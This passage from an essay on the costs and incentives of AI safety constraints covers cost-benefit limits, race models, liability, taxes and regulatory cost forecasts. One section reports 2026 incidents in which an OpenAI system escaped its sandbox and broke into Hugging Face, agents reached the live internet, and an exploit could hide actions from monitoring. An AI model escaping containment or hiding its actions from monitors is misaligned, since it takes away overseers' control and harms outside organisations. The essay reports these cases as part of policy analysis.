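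Averages are also of little use when the loss can happen only once. A company can offset occasional damage with the profits from many agents, but a society that has collapsed has no later profits to make up for the loss. And the people who would suffer may never have agreed to the risk or received any of the benefit.

These objections support a different rule, which sets a fixed cap on the chance of catastrophe, like an accident budget. No benefit, including higher profit, would justify exceeding the cap.

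But a cap also needs a probability, and someone has to decide where to set it. Any cap above zero accepts some risk in return for some benefit, so it makes the same trade-off without stating how much benefit justifies the risk. Part of the objection about averages is really about losses left out of the calculation. If a loss would bankrupt a company, the calculation should include all the income the company would have earned later, and it should include the loss of a society's future in the same way. Unfair distribution is harder to fix like this, because a total does not show who gains and who loses.

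A break-even calculation avoids some of the difficulty. A constraint that costs 27.75 over six months is worth adopting against a loss of 10 million if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than about 3 in a million. The developer only has to judge whether the reduction is larger than that, without estimating an exact probability. If informed people disagree even about this, the decision depends on whether the developer must show that the agent is safe or others must show that it is dangerous.

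### How the necessary spending changes with capability

This section has so far covered a single agent in training, with the danger held constant. Over successive generations of AI, both the danger and the spending needed to control it may change. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt describes this with a safety tax function, which gives the safety spending a technology needs at each level of capability, as a share of the spending on capability.

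Some problems have a lasting solution. Once builders know how to make fire-resistant materials, they can use them in much larger buildings without solving the problem again. Other problems keep growing with the technology, as computer security does when new systems give attackers new ways in. A technology can also have a difficult period in the middle. This table gives an invented example of each, with spending added up since the start:

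| Spent on capability | Safety spending needed: lasting solution | Safety spending needed: ongoing problem | Safety spending needed: difficult middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 (20%) | 10 (10%) | 5 (5%) |
| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| 10,000 | 50 (0.5%) | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |

A developer who always spends 10 percent on safety can handle the ongoing problem, but during the difficult middle period will have spent only 100 units when the technology needs 300. The long-run tax of 10 percent doesn't show this shortfall, so the peak tax matters as well as the level at which it settles.

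Cotton-Barratt guesses that the peak for AI will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, but the framework isn't based on data. Canale's experiments come closest to measuring such a function. For two of the risks he studied, the effort grew more slowly than model size, but his models were far below the level at which Cotton-Barratt expects the peak.

The spending needed to make a technology safe also depends on how much risk is acceptable, so each level of risk has its own spending curve. These curves lie close together when people understand the problem well, because a little extra spending reduces the risk a lot. When nobody knows how hard the problem is, the curves lie far apart, and the same spending could leave either a small risk or a large one.

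### Reserving costly safeguards for dangerous tasks

A high overhead on every task would be hard to sustain, but most tasks are harmless. A 2026 proposal would therefore reserve expensive, carefully vetted agents for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If such an agent costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, using it for 0.1 percent of tasks raises total costs by about 10 percent, and using it for 1 percent almost doubles them.

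The weak point is finding the dangerous tasks. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 tasks are dangerous, and a classifier catches 90 of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. The expensive agent then receives 1,089 tasks instead of 100, and total costs rise by 108 percent. The cost formula for filters applies here too, except that the fallback is expensive rather than weak. To keep the increase to 20 percent, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless task in 900, and it would still miss ten dangerous tasks.

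The proposal suggests that customers might choose the expensive agent for their most important work without needing a classifier to identify it, since some tasks, such as developing and deploying frontier AI models, are obviously critical. It also suggests that companies could redesign their work to confine the danger to a few steps, much as they let only a few employees use the bank account and make everyone else submit requests.

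Redesigning the work to limit what ordinary agents can reach seems more promising than leaving the choice to customers. Customers will pay to protect themselves from losses such as a failed database migration, but they have less reason to pay to protect strangers. The redesign also doesn't depend on predicting how dangerous each task is. It fails if an agent gets past the limit, or if a series of harmless-looking tasks adds up to a dangerous one.

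### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI system broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, during a test of its hacking abilities. It then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Yang Chen's article *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, published by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that researchers took about a week to discover this. OpenAI already had tools that could detect what a model was trying to do, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not used them in this test because it had underestimated the system.

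It is not known whether those tools would have stopped the break-in. But the case shows that a company can have a safeguard and fail to recognise where it is needed, which is the main risk of using safeguards only for dangerous tasks.

Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August. According to Yang, training of its next model, Astra, had stopped for more than two weeks, and the company's largest training run remained on hold. OpenAI reassigned many researchers and much computing power to safety work, including alignment and monitoring. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the decision to a series of research findings, including signs of misalignment, rather than to any single event.

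OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Outside evaluators separately found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

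OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since the Hugging Face break-in. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, The Tribune reports.

The two pauses used time, computing power and staff, as safety measures normally do. But they came after safety failures, so a cost-benefit test should count at least part of that use as harm rather than as the ordinary overhead of a constraint. An estimate that includes only damage to outsiders will miss that harm. In the six-month example, stopping the agent for two weeks would add about 50 to the loss from an incident. OpenAI has not said what its pauses cost, and earlier constraints might have caused their own delays without preventing the incidents.

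### Who pays, and who suffers the harm

A developer pays for a constraint through lower output and higher bills, while other people may suffer much of the harm it prevents. Suppose the developer in the six-month example would bear only 30 percent of any loss. The constraint then saves the developer 14.40 and costs 27.75, even on the falling path. The developer has a financial reason to reject it, although society would gain 20.25. The developer would gain only if it bore at least 58 percent of the loss.

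Competition makes this worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI is safe with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e = 1$, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

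When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the best choice of safety follows from a small change. Lowering safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival gains $se$ on average. But among $n$ equal teams, each would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, so the change also adds a risk of $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the risk balance when

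$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With maximum enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | $\mu$ | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
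| Everyone's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability | 3 | 0% | 40% |
| Its own capability | 3 | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 3 | 30% | 54% |

A larger $\mu$ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, and it always lowers the risk. Reducing the performance gap should have a similar effect, because a team then gains less by skipping safety. Reducing enmity also always lowers the risk, and when $\mu = 1$, halving enmity removes the risk entirely for two teams that know nothing.

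Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability and $\mu$ is 10, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and the winner among five teams is rarely weak. When enmity and $\mu$ are both low, the risk can be lower if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own.

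The model describes a single race with one winner and assumes every team knows how risky its choices are, so its percentages are not forecasts. But it shows how teams can choose to risk a disaster that would hurt them all.

A 2025 model by Tan, which Kapelko (2026) summarises in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, helps explain why. In one example, a project is worth 25 and costs the leader 10 to launch. The leader gets three quarters of the value and the follower a quarter. There is a 10 percent chance of an accident, in which case the project earns nothing and each lab suffers damage of 100. On average, the leader loses about 3 and the follower about 4, so each lab would rather lead than follow. The damage is the same for both labs, so it doesn't affect which position is better.

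### Liability, taxes and common rules

Under liability, a developer has to compensate people for the harm its agent causes. Full compensation would give the developer in the example the whole saving of 48, so it would adopt the constraint on the falling path, and no regulator would have to estimate the risk in advance. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If the developer has assets of 400, the constraint saves it only 19.20, and it will again skip it. Victims must also prove what caused the harm, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no functioning court to hear them.

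A tax makes the developer pay for the risk before anything goes wrong. Kapelko applies the usual principle, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, that the tax should equal the expected damage an action adds. The developer would pay 10 a month for the ungoverned agent and 2 for the governed one, so the constraint would save it 8 a month whether or not a loss occurs. The developer can choose the cheapest way to lower its risk and has a reason to look for cheaper ones. But the regulator needs a good estimate of the risk, which may not exist for rare disasters.

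Common rules require every developer they cover to adopt the constraint, so none of them can gain an advantage over the others by skipping it. The regulator has to set a standard and check that developers follow it, but doesn't have to price each agent's risk. The drawback is that a rule written for agents whose performance gap shrinks with training would also bind those whose gap stays at 10 percent, where the lost performance outweighs the harm avoided. Developers outside the regulator's reach can also still skip the constraint and gain an advantage over those who must follow it.

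Liability is probably enough for ordinary losses that a company can afford. For losses larger than any company could pay, a developer has to face the cost beforehand, through a tax, compulsory insurance or a rule. When nobody can estimate the risk well enough to set the tax or the premium, a rule that applies to all developers is the more practical choice.

All three need an authority that can enforce them, and no such authority covers every country. Kapelko proposes a voluntary alternative in which an intermediary helps AI labs share resources, charges a fee for the added risk and spends the money on alignment research. He proves that this can end the unprofitable race in his model, provided that little of the funded research also speeds up AI development. That condition is hard to guarantee, and he has not tested the scheme on real companies.

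### Whether forecasts overstate the cost

Developers and regulators usually have to estimate the cost of a safety rule before anyone has followed it. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared such estimates with later assessments for 28 environmental and workplace rules in the United States. The estimate of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

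Companies often found cheaper ways to comply with regulations. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999) describes the American programme to cut sulphur dioxide from power plants. Some early industry estimates put the cost at up to $1,500 a ton, but permits later sold for about $150 a ton. Smoke-cleaning equipment removed about 95 percent of the gas instead of the 80 to 85 percent that analysts had assumed, and plants found they could burn much more low-sulphur coal.

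For rules from two federal agencies, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too high about as often as they were too low. Total costs were lower than forecast partly because the rules removed less pollution than expected. In some cases, companies had not fully complied. When a rule removed less pollution, its benefits were probably smaller too. Similarly, a safety rule for AI agents would appear to reduce task performance less if the agents stopped following it.

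Unlike other rules, those that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, had consistently lower unit costs than forecast. This gives some support to taxes over fixed rules, since taxes and permits both reward companies for finding cheaper methods.

Later reviews are less one-sided. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, cites a 2005 government review of 40 rules, in which 16 cost forecasts were too high, 12 too low and 12 about right. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, found that cost forecasts were too high in six of eight federal cases and too low in two. In one of those two, the price of biofuel credits exceeded the official cost estimate by as much as 1,400 percent. Forecasts of benefits were also too high more often than too low. Morgenstern warns that the cases are too few and too varied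 for statistical conclusions.

Simpson also explains why frequent overestimates don't prove bias. Suppose a rule has an 80 percent chance of costing 50 and a 20 percent chance of costing 300. An unbiased forecast would be 100, which is too high four times out of five, and the average ratio of forecast to actual cost would be about 1.7 rather than 1. In a statistical test designed to avoid these problems, he found no significant bias in 18 pairs of estimates, though with so few pairs a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed. He concluded that the forecasts' main problem may be inaccuracy rather than bias.

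Much of the error comes from predicting how companies will respond. *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) examined studies of 13 environmental rules. Forecasts were most often wrong because forecasters misjudged what would have happened without the rule or allowed too little for new technology. Their 2021 working paper, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, found that companies had complied in substantially different ways than expected for nearly 70 percent of the rules.

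For AI rules, there is weak evidence in the other direction. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, a LessWrong post, asked language models to estimate the cost of complying with proposed and recent rules. Their estimates were consistently much higher than the official ones, and the post takes this as a sign that officials underestimate the cost. But both sets of estimates are forecasts, and nobody yet knows the actual costs.

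A forecaster's interests can bias the forecast. Simpson describes a study of 12 rules in which the estimates came mostly from the affected industries, and 11 were more than twice the actual cost. An AI developer that opposes a constraint has a similar reason to present the first month's gap as permanent. In the six-month example, that would give a forecast of 60 when the actual figure might be 27.75. A developer that wants to appear safe has a reason to assume the gap will close. A regulator should therefore ask for measurements at several points in training and calculate the result both for a gap that persists and for one that closes.
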